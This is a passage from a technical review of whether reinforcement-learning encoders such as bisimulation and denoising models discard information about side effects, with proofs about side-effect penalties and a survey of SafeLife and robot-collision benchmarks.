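The other version has no $z$, so anything that responds to actions has to go into $x$ or else appear in $y$ as if it had happened by itself. The second outcome is possible because training penalizes information in $y$ less than information in $x$. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase once in a thousand steps. If $y$ models this as a chance event, the surprise is $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats, which adds about the same penalty as 0.86 nats in $x$. Storing the event in $x$ adds almost no penalty if the model can predict exactly how the vase will break. If the model's uncertainty about this exceeds about one nat, storing the event in $y$ gives the lower penalty, and the policy doesn't receive information about the breakage. This idealized calculation suggests that even the version meant to keep everything controllable in $x$ may leave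 out rare accidents whose details are hard to predict.

### A desk with movable blocks

In the RoboDesk experiment, a simulated arm faces a desk and a large television. Pressing a green button tints the television picture green. The agent earns reward for moving the arm close to the button, pressing it, and making the picture greener. The television plays natural videos, the lights flicker, the camera shakes and the button's sensor drifts. Wang and colleagues list the blocks on the desk, the desk's handle and "other movable objects" as controllable but irrelevant to reward, so the arm could sweep a block onto the floor without losing any reward.

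The paper compared Denoised MDP with Dreamer and with Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), an earlier method that splits a model into signal and noise. Dreamer kept everything, and TIA failed to separate out any of the distractions. In Denoised MDP, $x$ followed the arm, the button, the desk light and the green tint. Its policy's expected return was 628, against 519 and 436 for the other two.

The blocks are oddly missing from this list, since Wang and colleagues used the version that is supposed to keep everything the agent can control. This is probably because of how they displayed the results. Their pictures show only what changes from frame to frame, and the frames came from a policy that had learned to press the button, with some random variation added to its actions. If the arm never hit a block, the pictures can't show where the model would have recorded the hit.

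A further test measured how well each encoder's output could predict the arm's nine joint positions, after extra training on between 5,000 and 150,000 labelled images. Denoised MDP gave the most accurate final predictions across a wide range of training-set sizes. The same test on the blocks' positions would have come close to a test for side effects.

Wang and colleagues also tested cheetah running, walking and reaching for a target, three tasks from the Control Suite. In the noisy-sensor condition, the brightness of a patch of background video disturbs a sensor that affects the reward, so the video plays the same role as the weather in the curtain example.

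| Average return over three tasks | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 770 | 849 | 297 |
| Video background | 598 | 407 | 228 | 188 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 261 | 212 | 80 |
| Video and moving camera | 254 | 152 | 99 | 68 |

Results varied a lot across the five runs, but Denoised MDP scored highest of these methods in every noisy condition. (CURL, which trains on random crops of the image, scored 390 with the moving camera.) Nothing in the four conditions belongs in the bird's cell, because the agent can control only the robot's own body.

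The version designed to ignore the bird appears only in a side comparison on the cheetah task, where it often did slightly worse and took 26 hours to train instead of 23. So these experiments are good evidence that the method filters out moving backgrounds and camera shake, but they don't test what it does with an object the robot has knocked over.

### A change that never reaches reward

Whether an encoder loses the information that a vase is broken depends on how the breakage relates to reward. If the breakage can't change any later reward, the intact and broken rooms belong to the same bisimulation group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that bisimilar systems can simulate each other, so whatever an agent can do in one it can do in the other. A robot can put flowers in the vase only in the intact room, but the groups don't record flowers, so this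 difference doesn't put the rooms in separate groups.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong illustrate bisimulation with a coffee-pouring robot. It can ignore both the paint on the walls and any stray objects on the counter, because neither makes much difference to how it should pour. The bisimulation criterion doesn't distinguish between the two, even though the robot's arm could knock the objects onto the floor but can't change the paint.

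Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, tested a trained encoder for this kind of loss. They ran DBC's software in a two-dimensional maze, where the input was the agent's coordinates plus five dimensions of random noise. Reward depended either on the distance to a fixed goal, and therefore on both coordinates, or only on the horizontal coordinate. They measured how much the code varied with each input. With the horizontal-only reward, the code became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate, even though the agent could change that coordinate by moving. The loss was partial and concerned the agent's own position rather than an object, but the result shows that the problem affects trained encoders as well as the ideal metric.

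### A change that reaches reward late or weakly

Breakage can affect reward and still barely change the code. The bisimulation distance shrinks with each step of delay between the breakage and its effect on reward, and it can shrink further if the designer gives the next-state term a smaller weight, $c_T$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong got surprisingly strong results with $c_T$ smaller than the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $c_T$ is 0.9, a deduction 20 steps after the breakage keeps 82% of its size in the robot's value, but only 12% in the distance between the codes. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong speculate that the critic, which trains with $\gamma$, may restore some of the longer-term information.

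Weak rewards have a similar effect, because the largest difference in reward limits how far apart any two codes should be. With a weight of 1 on the reward difference and $c_T = 0.9$, if rewards differ by at most 0.001, no two codes should be more than 0.01 apart. The difference between the vases has to fit within that range, along with every other difference the robot needs.

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevent the embedding collapse that comes with rare rewards by replacing the actual reward difference with the difference between two noisy predictions. If two states have the same predicted reward and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the predictions differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $1.13\sigma$, so the target distance stays above zero. This helped their agents explore when rewards were rare.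 But the noise doesn't depend on what distinguishes the two states, so where reward is zero, it pushes the encoder to separate an intact vase from a broken one no more than a clear sky from a cloudy one.

### A change that matters only off the current policy

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of bisimulation. Comparing states under every action can be too strict, because the representation has to account for policies the agent may never choose, while comparing them only under the current policy can be too weak, because the metric and the representation have to change whenever the policy does.

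In the earlier room with two routes, shards block the right-hand route, but the robot always goes left, so the on-policy distance between the intact room and the broken room is zero. If somebody later puts a sofa across the left-hand route, the robot has to try the right. The shards then reduce its reward, and the encoder can learn to represent them.

This comes too late for a stepwise penalty, which was calculated when the vase broke. The two rooms had the same code at that moment, so the penalty was zero.

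### A change that matters to other people or to later tasks

The robot only has to cross the room today, but the vase's owner may want to put flowers in it tomorrow. If the robot breaks the vase, its encoder treats the breakage like any other that doesn't affect reward, even though this one harms the owner.

*Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (2022) describes a robot near two people. Its bisimulation abstraction includes one person's position relative to the robot and leaves out the other's. The paper presents this as a strength, since a mistake about the second person's position can't affect the robot's performance. But if the robot blocked the second person's way, the abstraction would not show it.

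The same difficulty arises with later tasks, even when the robot has to do them itself. In an example from *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), an abstraction learned while opening door A contains only door A, so it is useless for opening door B. A robot that jammed door B while opening door A could finish its task without representing the damage.

Designers could make the vase and the door reward-relevant by adding training tasks that involve flower arranging and door B. However, they would then have to anticipate what other people will want, which is the problem that a general penalty on side effects was supposed to avoid.

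### Why a penalty may not repair the encoder

A bisimulation encoder keeps whatever affects reward. Adding a side-effect penalty to the reward and retraining the encoder can therefore make it distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, but only if the penalty differs between them. A penalty computed from the original encoder's groups, which merged the two, is the same for both.

To see why, take any bisimulation for the original task. At each step, the penalty compares the group $G$ that the agent reaches by its action $a$ with the group $H$ it would have reached by doing nothing, $\varnothing$. This is the stepwise inaction baseline. Let $D(G,H)$ be any measure of deviation between groups. The penalized reward is

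$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta \sum_{G,H} P(G\,|\,s,a)\,P(H\,|\,s,\varnothing)\,D(G,H).$$

Now take two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ from the same group.

1. Their task rewards $R(s_i,a)$ and $R(s_j,a)$ are equal, by the definition of bisimulation.
2. Both states lead to each group $G$ with the same probability under action $a$, by the same definition.
3. Doing nothing is also an action, so both states lead to each group $H$ with the same probability under $\varnothing$.
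4. Every term in the formula is therefore the same for $s_i$ and $s_j$, so $R'(s_i,a) = R'(s_j,a)$.
5. The penalty changes the reward but not the way the world moves, so the transition condition still holds.

The old groups thus satisfy both bisimulation conditions for the new reward. The coarsest bisimulation for that reward is at least as coarse as the old groups, so the bisimulation objective does not require the encoder to separate states that differ only in the vases.

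When the robot walks straight across the six-state room, the penalty compares the far-side group with the near-side group. If $D$ is 1 for this pair and $\beta$ is 0.2, the robot loses 0.1 for time and 0.2 as a penalty on that step, whether the vase breaks or was already broken.

The argument also applies to baselines that let the agent idle for several steps before comparing outcomes, because states in the same group have the same probability of leading to each group at every later step. An information bottleneck doesn't solve the problem either, because if the penalized reward doesn't depend on the vase, recording the vase's condition uses up information without improving any prediction of reward.

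The formula assumes that the results of acting and of idling are independent draws. If a simulator uses the same random events, such as weather, in both cases, the grouping must also preserve how often $G$ and $H$ occur together, which it does automatically when transitions are deterministic. The proof also requires states in the same group to behave alike when the agent does nothing, but the on-policy metric guarantees this only for actions the policy takes. The vase that doesn't affect reward meets the stronger condition that grouped states behave alike under every action, so the proof applies to it.

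### The same result for attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Suppose each auxiliary reward is a function of the code, so that $R_k(s,a) = f_k(G_s,a)$, where $G_s$ is the group that contains $s$. The agent can compute the value of each goal by starting from zero and repeatedly applying

$$Q_k(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; f_k(G_s,a) + \gamma \sum_{G} P(G\,|\,s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_k(G,a').$$

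Every state starts with a value of zero. If the states in a group have equal values after one round, they also have equal values after the next, because they share $f_k$ and the transition probabilities. The final values therefore depend only on the group. AUP's penalty is a sum of differences between these values, and its scale is a sum of the values, so the AUP reward is the same throughout each group and the old groups are again a valid bisimulation.

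In the earlier example with a flower goal and a window goal, only the window goal can be a function of a code that leaves out the vase. Walking straight across raises that goal's value from 10 to 11, so the penalty is 1 on a scale of 10. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.07, whether the vase breaks now or was already broken. Adding a thousand random functions of the code as auxiliary rewards would not make the penalty depend on whether the agent broke the vase.

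Naiff and Goel show that relative reachability and attainable utility both belong to a class of measures based on differences in value. The argument extends to any member of this class whose underlying rewards depend only on the code.

### A penalty from outside the encoder

The proof fails if the penalty depends on something the encoder left out. In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of actual states and obtained the baseline from a simulator. A software log, a second camera system or a person who notices the shards could also supply the missing information.

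Suppose such a source penalizes the robot by 0.5 for breaking the vase. The reward for walking straight across is then 0.5 lower when the vase is intact than when it is already broken. With $c = 0.9$, the two starting rooms are at least $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ apart under the all-action metric, so retraining would favor an encoder that separates them.

The encoder must be retrained, because with a frozen encoder the robot receives the penalty but can't detect when it applies. If the vase is intact half the time, walking straight carries an average penalty of 0.25, while the detour reduces reward by only 0.1, so the robot always takes the detour. If the vase is intact only one time in ten, the average penalty falls to 0.05, so the robot always walks straight and breaks every intact vase in its path.

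Even with retraining, an on-policy encoder may lose what it has learned. Once the robot always takes the detour, it receives the same rewards in both rooms, so their on-policy distance returns to zero. Old breakages in the memory would slow this down. Also, if the source penalizes only the moment of breakage, the shards behind the robot have no further effect on reward, so the training objective does not require the encoder to represent them.

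### Side effects that obstruct the task

Training also encourages the encoder to keep a side effect that gets in the agent's way. If shards slow the robot down, or a RoboDesk block rolls in front of the green button, the change affects the task reward even without a side-effect penalty. The representation learned by DBC's driving agent kept obstacles for much the same reason.

The size of the difference between codes then depends on how much the change inconveniences the agent. A cheap chair pushed into the doorway could delay the robot by ten steps, while a valuable vase broken in a corner doesn't delay it at all. A penalty based on the code would be large for the chair and zero for the vase. The designer can correct the scale of the penalties by adjusting $\beta$, but that can't make the penalty for the vase larger than the penalty for the chair.

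### Encoders that leak

Real encoders don't match the ideal metric, so they can retain traces of information that the metric would discard. In the maze experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues found that DBC's code mostly ignored noise that was independent from one step to the next, but was significantly more sensitive to noise that was correlated over time. They attribute this to the dynamics model, which can predict future noise from present noise and so predicts different next codes for states that differ only in noise.

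The target-distance calculation suggests that persistent differences fade more slowly. If two codes differ only in noise, and a fraction $\rho$ of the difference carries over to the next step, each round of exact matching multiplies the distance between them by about $\gamma\rho$. Independent noise has $\rho = 0$ and disappears in one round. A broken vase stays broken, so $\rho = 1$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance it creates shrinks by only 1% per round. Permanent damage may therefore be among the last things such an encoder loses. But the agent's vertical coordinate also carried over from step to step, and the code still became much less sensitive to it when it stopped affecting reward.

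Methods that separate signal from noise can also confuse the two. The project page for *Denoised MDPs* reports that TIA did this on the reaching task with a video background, treating the robot's position as noise and the background as signal.

A leak can also interact with the penalty. The proof assumed a penalty computed from settled groups, but suppose the program recomputes it from the encoder's latest codes throughout training. The codes for the two starting rooms differ by a small amount $\delta$, in an entry that records nothing else, and the robot's policy is to walk straight across. The vase is broken after the crossing in both cases, so the next codes are identical. The idle baseline has an intact vase in one case and a broken one in the other, so the penalties differ by $\beta\delta$. DBC's new target distance is therefore $\beta\delta$.

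Each round multiplies the trace by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a trace of 0.01 falls to about 0.00001 in ten rounds. At $\beta = 2$, it grows to about 10, unless a limit on the size of the codes stops it. A heavy penalty could therefore restore a distinction that the encoder had nearly lost, although a trace of exactly zero stays at zero for any $\beta$. This effect may be temporary, because once the penalty is large enough to make the robot take the detour, the two rooms give the same rewards again and the trace shrinks by 1% per round as before.

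## What do side-effect experiments show about the choice of representation?

No published experiment appears to have measured the side effects of an agent given a side-effect penalty computed from a bisimulation encoder, or from a bottleneck that keeps only what the task needs. The argument that such a penalty misses the vase therefore rests on proofs and on small tests of what encoders retain. The nearest evidence comes from SafeLife, a game-like environment where researchers compared penalties computed from different descriptions of the same board. Tests of robot arms working among objects they were never told to touch are also relevant.

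### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its environment on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Many patterns stay still under these rules, but adding or removing one cell can make them collapse or spread.

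The agent walks around the board and adds or removes cells next to it. It earns three points for each new cell in a blue goal square and one point for each red cell it removes. The green patterns among the goals are visible and fragile, but they are not part of the reward function. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to test whether an agent can avoid damage nobody has described to it, so they also rule out training penalties specific to green cells. The green cells resemble the vase, but a green pattern can sometimes hinder the task, which would be a reason for a bisimulation encoder to keep it.

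To score side effects, the program lets the board run for 1,000 steps after the episode and records how often each square holds a green cell. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted, then computes the earth mover's distance between the two frequency maps. The score is based on the whole board, so it includes damage even if the agent's representation omits it.

Agents trained without a penalty achieved 76% of the possible performance on the removal task and caused 27% of the possible green damage. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to head for their goals. After that, the agents improved at the task but caused no fewer side effects.

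### Penalizing every changed cell

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a penalty that needs no encoder. It subtracts a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting value, except for the agent and its goals. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random regardless of what the agent does. The table gives performance and side effects as fractions of their maximum.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Performance | Green damage | Yellow change |
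|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Creating cells, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Removing cells, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

On still boards, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer, with a modest loss of performance. On boards with spawners, a penalty of 1.5 nearly stopped the agent from creating anything. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 left performance almost intact, but the side effect on the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 (about what chance alone produces) to 0.91. Removing yellow cells brings the board closer to its starting state, so the penalty gave the agent an incentive to suppress them. Its episodes grew from 131 steps to 988.

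This is good evidence that a detector needs some invariance, but it doesn't show that the encoder has to supply it. The penalty used the starting state as its baseline, which causes the same trouble with the sushi on the conveyor belt. An inaction baseline would remove some of the yellow cells from the comparison, provided the idle copy of the board drew the same random numbers. Even then, walking past a yellow pattern changes how it develops, because no cell next to the agent can come alive or die. Coarser features may not help enough either. Lindner and colleagues point out that small disturbances in a chaotic environment can grow until they affect coarse features too.

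### A penalty from a one-number code

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation (AUP) to SafeLife. The original gridworld version drew its auxiliary goals at random over individual states. SafeLife has billions of states, so the agent could never learn the value of such goals. Turner and colleagues took the auxiliary goal from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. Training has three phases:

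1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and the autoencoder learns to compress the resulting screens into a single number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. For a million steps, the agent learns how much of this reward it can collect after each action.
3. For 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the SafeLife task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The autoencoder's training objective did not refer to green cells or to the task. Because the autoencoder was variational, the objective penalized information much as a bottleneck does, but the model kept information that helped to reconstruct the screen rather than to earn reward.

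The comparison included the penalty on changed cells and a version of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels. Side effects in the table are relative to those of an unpenalized agent trained with the same algorithm.

| Task | AUP, autoencoder | AUP, random sum | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green patterns (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | no better than a different unpenalized learner | also low, with less reward |
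| Creating cells, more green patterns (append-still) | 63% | slightly worse than the autoencoder | lower, with less reward |
| Creating cells, spawners (append-spawn) | 39% | 52% | usually no reward at all |
| Removing cells (prune-still-easy) | about 75% | about 100% | much lower, with slower progress |

On append-spawn, the agent with the autoencoder also earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward. (One sentence in the paper says the random sum did extremely poorly on this task, but the results and discussion that follow say it worked well.) The agent penalized for changed cells wandered erratically. On the still boards it often did less damage than AUP, because the agent itself caused nearly every change there.

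### How much of this was due to the encoder?

These results show that a useful penalty can be based on a very small code that ignores the task. They are weaker evidence about what the code must contain, because only the auxiliary reward depended on the code. The autoencoder received shrunken greyscale screens, while the policy and the network that predicted future auxiliary reward received the full state of the board.

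That difference matters because a damaged pattern may leave the code unchanged now and change it later. Suppose that breaking a pattern eventually lowers the code by 0.01 at every step from then on, and the agent can't make up the loss. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.97, this adds up to about 0.33. A network that receives the whole board can learn to anticipate the loss when the agent breaks the pattern, but one that receives only the present code can't if that code is the same for the intact and broken patterns.

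The earlier proof about AUP doesn't apply to the SafeLife experiments, because it assumes that states with the same code have the same future codes. A bisimulation encoder meets that assumption, but an encoder that compresses an image into one number generally won't. The experiments therefore don't show whether AUP would work with an encoder that permanently merges damaged and undamaged states.

The random sum comes closest to isolating the encoder's effect, since it kept AUP's baseline and measure of change. It prevented fewer side effects than the autoencoder version on all four tasks, which suggests that the autoencoder supplied a more useful signal. But the paper lists a penalty weight of 0.001 for the random sum and a final weight of 0.1 for the autoencoder version. A sum over many pixels may also be much larger than the autoencoder's output, so the two penalties' effective strengths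 are hard to compare.

More information in the code didn't reliably make the agent safer. Turner and colleagues tried codes with 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries, using random weighted sums of the entries as auxiliary rewards. For most sets of levels, agents with larger codes caused more side effects. They suggest that these rewards were harder to learn, which made the agent's estimates of its own abilities worse. With a one-entry code, however, the agent's reward fell as the number of training levels grew. When every episode used a new level, a 16-entry code still showed signs of reducing side effects substantially without reducing reward.

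In this sweep, the default one-number setting left just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects, on the same easy task that had produced the 27.8% figure. Results depended considerably on which levels the program happened to generate. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn the task. If so, shorter episodes could partly explain the drop in side effects. Episodes on append-spawn were a third shorter with the penalty than without it. But on append-still the penalty made them much longer, about 780 steps against 472, and side effects still fell to 63%, so shorter episodes can't fully explain the drop.

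One arbitrary reward can protect patterns it wasn't designed for, and Turner and colleagues suggest this is because destroying a pattern lowers the agent's ability to collect many different rewards at once. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this idea more precise by treating the AUP penalty as a sampled estimate of a distance between states, defined over a distribution of reward functions. A bisimulation metric, by contrast, compares states for a single reward. If that reward is the SafeLife score, the metric can set the distance between an intact and a broken green pattern to zero.

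A later SafeLife penalty compares actions instead of states. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) train a separate "safe" agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, then penalize the task agent when its action probabilities differ from the safe agent's. The safe agent carried over to tasks it had not trained on, with results comparable to those of a direct penalty. The method doesn't use the task agent's encoding to measure damage, but it relies on the simulator to define what counts as damage, so it avoids the encoder problem only where such a signal exists.

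### Robots that paint out objects

Robotics now provides a more direct example of removing "irrelevant" information. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Extra objects on the table often make these models perform worse, so some researchers edit the objects out of the image.

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a program that uses a general vision-language model to identify objects the task doesn't need. It blurs each of these objects in turn and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes. If the movement changes by more than 2 millimetres, the program paints the object out of the image. With BYOVLA, the robot model Octo put a carrot on a plate in roughly 67% of trials with five extra objects in view, about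 as often as it did without them. The extra objects never affected the path the arm needed to take, and the paper reports only success rates. Hancock and colleagues list bisimulation and information bottlenecks as other ways of making a robot attend only to what its task needs.

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that protects only the robot and the objects named in the instruction from being painted out. For "put spoon on towel", it finds the forks, knives and spatulas in the first camera frame and fills their outlines with table texture. Later frames reuse the edited image. With 18 similar-looking distractors on the table, painting them out raised the success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%, over 200 episodes per condition. On a task with a carrot and a plate, the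 model consistently did worse with this method than without it.

Song and colleagues call their filter a "semantic information bottleneck". The forks it removes are solid and within the arm's reach, unlike a video behind a simulated cheetah. The policy can't see a removed fork, so it can avoid one only by chance. If the arm pushes a fork, the stored picture no longer matches the table, a limitation that Song and colleagues acknowledge. A fork that moves only slightly would stay hidden under the painted patch, while one that slides further would presumably reappear in the live part of the image. The filter might well reduce collisions by making the policy less easily distracted, but they didn't count contacts, so nobody knows whether the gain in success came with more knocked objects or fewer.

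Before the main task, the robot in *StageCraft* (2026) clears the workspace of the distracting objects most likely to make it fail. This may be harmless on a laboratory table, but it means rearranging someone's belongings to make the robot's job easier, and a success rate would measure only the benefit.

### Counting the objects a robot disturbs

Other robot tests do count such contacts. *RedVLA* (2026), which searches for scenes where these models behave dangerously, describes arms that knocked over a wine bottle while carrying a bowl or reaching for tomato sauce. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built SafeLIBERO to measure how often such collisions happen. They took 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and placed an everyday object either near the target or in the arm's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 episodes, and a collision doesn't end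 the episode.

The robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 57.8% of the tasks but avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes. Hu and colleagues added a separate safety layer. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, depth cameras locate it, and a program changes the planned movement just enough to keep the gripper clear. Collision-free episodes rose to 68.9% and task success to 67.5%. The safety layer got its information about the obstacle from outside the policy, just as a second camera system would provide information about the vase.

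$\pi_{0.5}$ may have had no representation of the obstacles, but it may equally have represented them and never learned to avoid them, because the original LIBERO tasks rarely bring the arm near an object it could hit. Results from OpenVLA-OFT, another robot model, support the second explanation. It avoided collisions in about 11% of Hu and colleagues' episodes, based on the results for the four groups of tasks (the paper prints an average of 5.7%, which doesn't match them). In *SafeDojo* (2026), the same kind of model was trained on demonstrations with obstacles near the target. When tested with obstacles in the path instead, it avoided collisions in 38% to 96% of episodes depending on the task, or about 71% on average. Most of the difference between the two papers' results seems to come from the training data.

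*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reads the intended target from the policy's attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its output. It uses a separate tracker to locate everything else on the table, so its results don't show that the policy represents the other objects. Some SafeLIBERO collisions may be hard for any policy to avoid. *DetAug* (2026) dropped several tasks because every available demonstration of handling the target would have collided with the obstacle.

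*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) measures displacement rather than contact. It counts an object collision when anything other than the target moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. The benchmark has 80 tasks in simulated offices and kitchens, with 6 to 15 extra objects placed where a successful movement would normally pass. Object collisions occurred in 3% of episodes in tidy scenes. In cluttered scenes, they occurred in 27% of episodes for $\pi_{0.5}$, 35% for X-VLA and 37% for $\pi_0$.

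In cluttered scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 61% of its tasks but only 48% without a collision, so about a fifth of its successes involved hitting an object or pressing hard against furniture. Li and colleagues also changed the lighting, blurred the images and shifted the pixels. On a subset of 12 tasks, the model's collision rate stayed at 24% under these changes and its success rate rose slightly, from 65% to 69%. A robot can therefore be robust to visual distractions and still disturb objects in many episodes, so a distraction benchmark is a poor substitute for a side-effect test.

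Better demonstrations help here too, but perhaps less than they appear to. When Li and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ only on tidy scenes, it succeeded without a collision in 15.8% of cluttered episodes. Training only on cluttered scenes, with demonstrations planned to avoid collisions, raised this to 38.3%. But overall success rose by almost the same factor, from 23.8% to 55.4%, so close to a third of the successes involved a collision under both training sets. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) likewise found that more varied training data made behaviour safer, but not fully safe.

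### A direct test with paired scenes

Collision counts measure what the robot did, and they can't show whether its encoder retained the result. A test of that needs pairs of scenes in which only one thing differs. Suppose researchers train an arm to lift a cube, with a bottle standing within reach that has no effect on reward. They freeze the encoder and prepare three kinds of pair from the same stored moments:

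- In a *damage pair*, the robot, cube and background are identical, but the bottle stands in one scene and lies on its side in the other. The fallen position comes from an episode in which the arm actually knocked the bottle over.
- In a *background pair*, every object is in the same place and only the scenery or lighting differs. The experimenters scale this change so that the images differ by about as much as they do in a damage pair.
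- In a *target pair*, only the cube has moved, by a few centimetres.

The experimenters have to confirm that the fallen bottle doesn't affect reward. They can run the policy from both halves of each damage pair with the same random numbers and discard any pair in which the rewards differ. They should repeat this with other actions, since the bottle might block a route the policy never takes. An encoder that reads several frames needs a short matching clip for each half.

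Let $D_{\text{damage}}$, $D_{\text{background}}$ and $D_{\text{target}}$ be the average distances between codes. Dividing the first two by $D_{\text{target}}$ makes encoders with different scales comparable, and a $D_{\text{target}}$ near zero reveals a collapsed code. The ideal encoders should give these results:

| Encoder keeps | $D_{\text{damage}}/D_{\text{target}}$ | $D_{\text{background}}/D_{\text{target}}$ |
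|---|---|---|
| only what affects reward | 0 | 0 |
| everything except exogenous noise | above 0 | 0 |
| the whole image | above 0 | above 0 |

The denoising factor can't distinguish the first two rows, because it never varies the bottle alone. Real encoders will fall between the rows, so the comparison needs an untrained network as a control and several training runs for each method. The experimenters should also train a small classifier to tell from the code whether the bottle is standing. If it succeeds even though $D_{\text{damage}}$ is tiny, the code still contains that information, but a penalty based on distance would barely reflect it.

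VIBES, a bisimulation method from Freed and colleagues, would be a good candidate for this test. It discards information only because its code has limited capacity, so repeating the test with progressively smaller codes would show whether the bottle disappears at the same capacity as the background or later.

SafeLife could supply a version that needs fewer resources, with a broken green pattern as the damage and newly randomized yellow cells as the background. For real robots, *Prism-GRPO* (2026) offers a way to find accidents by using a model to judge, from frames of a robot's attempt, whether the robot visibly moved anything other than the target.

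A second stage would test the penalty by training four agents, one for each combination of policy input and penalty input, where each input is either the code or the full state. Turner and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the two inputs, because their policy and value networks both received the full board. If, with the same policy input, the arm knocks over fewer bottles when the penalty uses the full state but not when it uses the code, then the encoder makes the penalty fail.

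## Is it enough to represent what the agent controls?

If reward is a poor guide to what an encoder may discard, a natural alternative is a noise filter, which discards only what is exogenous and so keeps the vase. Such an encoder is difficult to train because nobody labels which parts of a camera image the robot can change. Most methods rely on the robot's record of its own actions, because changes that the robot caused, unlike a passing cloud, can help to reveal what it did.

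### Guessing the action from its result

An inverse dynamics model takes the codes of two successive observations and predicts the action between them. Training, which needs no reward, adjusts the encoder to make this prediction easier, and a limit on the code's size makes the encoder discard information that doesn't help.

Looking only one step ahead can lose a lot of information. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a track with positions numbered 0 to 8. A code that keeps only the remainder after dividing the position by 3 is enough to identify every action, because a step to the right always changes the remainder differently from a step to the left. But the code gives positions 0, 3 and 6 the same value, although they are far apart.

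Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, address this with a method called AC-State. It predicts the first action on the way to an observation $k$ steps later, with the loss

$$-\ln P\big(a_t \,|\, \phi(x_t),\, \phi(x_{t+k}),\, k\big),$$

where training draws $k$ at random between 1 and a maximum $K$. On the track, three steps right from position 3 lead to position 6 and three steps left lead to position 0. The remainder is the same for both, so an encoder that has to identify the first action must now separate them. Among all the encoders that predict equally well, AC-State is meant to find the one with the fewest distinct codes. In practice it adds an information bottleneck and rounds the codes.

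In a robot-arm test like the one for RepDIB, a one-step inverse model merged three distant positions of the arm, while AC-State distinguished all nine positions. In another test, each image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent. When the researchers trained AC-State on one agent's actions, the code recorded that agent's position and omitted the other mazes.

Lamb and colleagues designed AC-State to represent whatever the agent can control, such as an object a robot arm can move, and whatever affects that control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. They prove that AC-State recovers all of this given enough data, but the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps. As they note, this rules out irreversible changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover breaking a vase. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, which they say makes the method infeasible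 for a robot that interacts with several objects.

### Loops that a multi-step model confuses

AC-State can fail even when every change is reversible. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) give a four-state example in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*. A robot's only choice is at home, where it can take a long loop with two stops or a short loop with one. It can get from any state to any other within three steps, so AC-State's proof implies that $K = 3$ is enough. But starting from home, four is the smallest number of steps after which the robot could be at either the long loop's second stop or the short loop's stop. With one, two or three steps, telling those two stops apart never helps to identify the first action, so the encoder merges them.

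In this example, $K = 4$ would be enough. Levine and colleagues prove that $K = 2D^2 + D$ is always enough unless the environment is periodic, and they construct environments in which any $K$ below roughly $D^2/2$ fails.

When the environment is periodic, no $K$ is large enough. Suppose both loops have two stops, so that the robot returns home every third step. The model needs information about which loop the robot took, but not about which stop it has reached, because the number of steps already determines the stop. The encoder therefore merges the two stops on each loop, and its code can't be used to predict whether the next step leads home.

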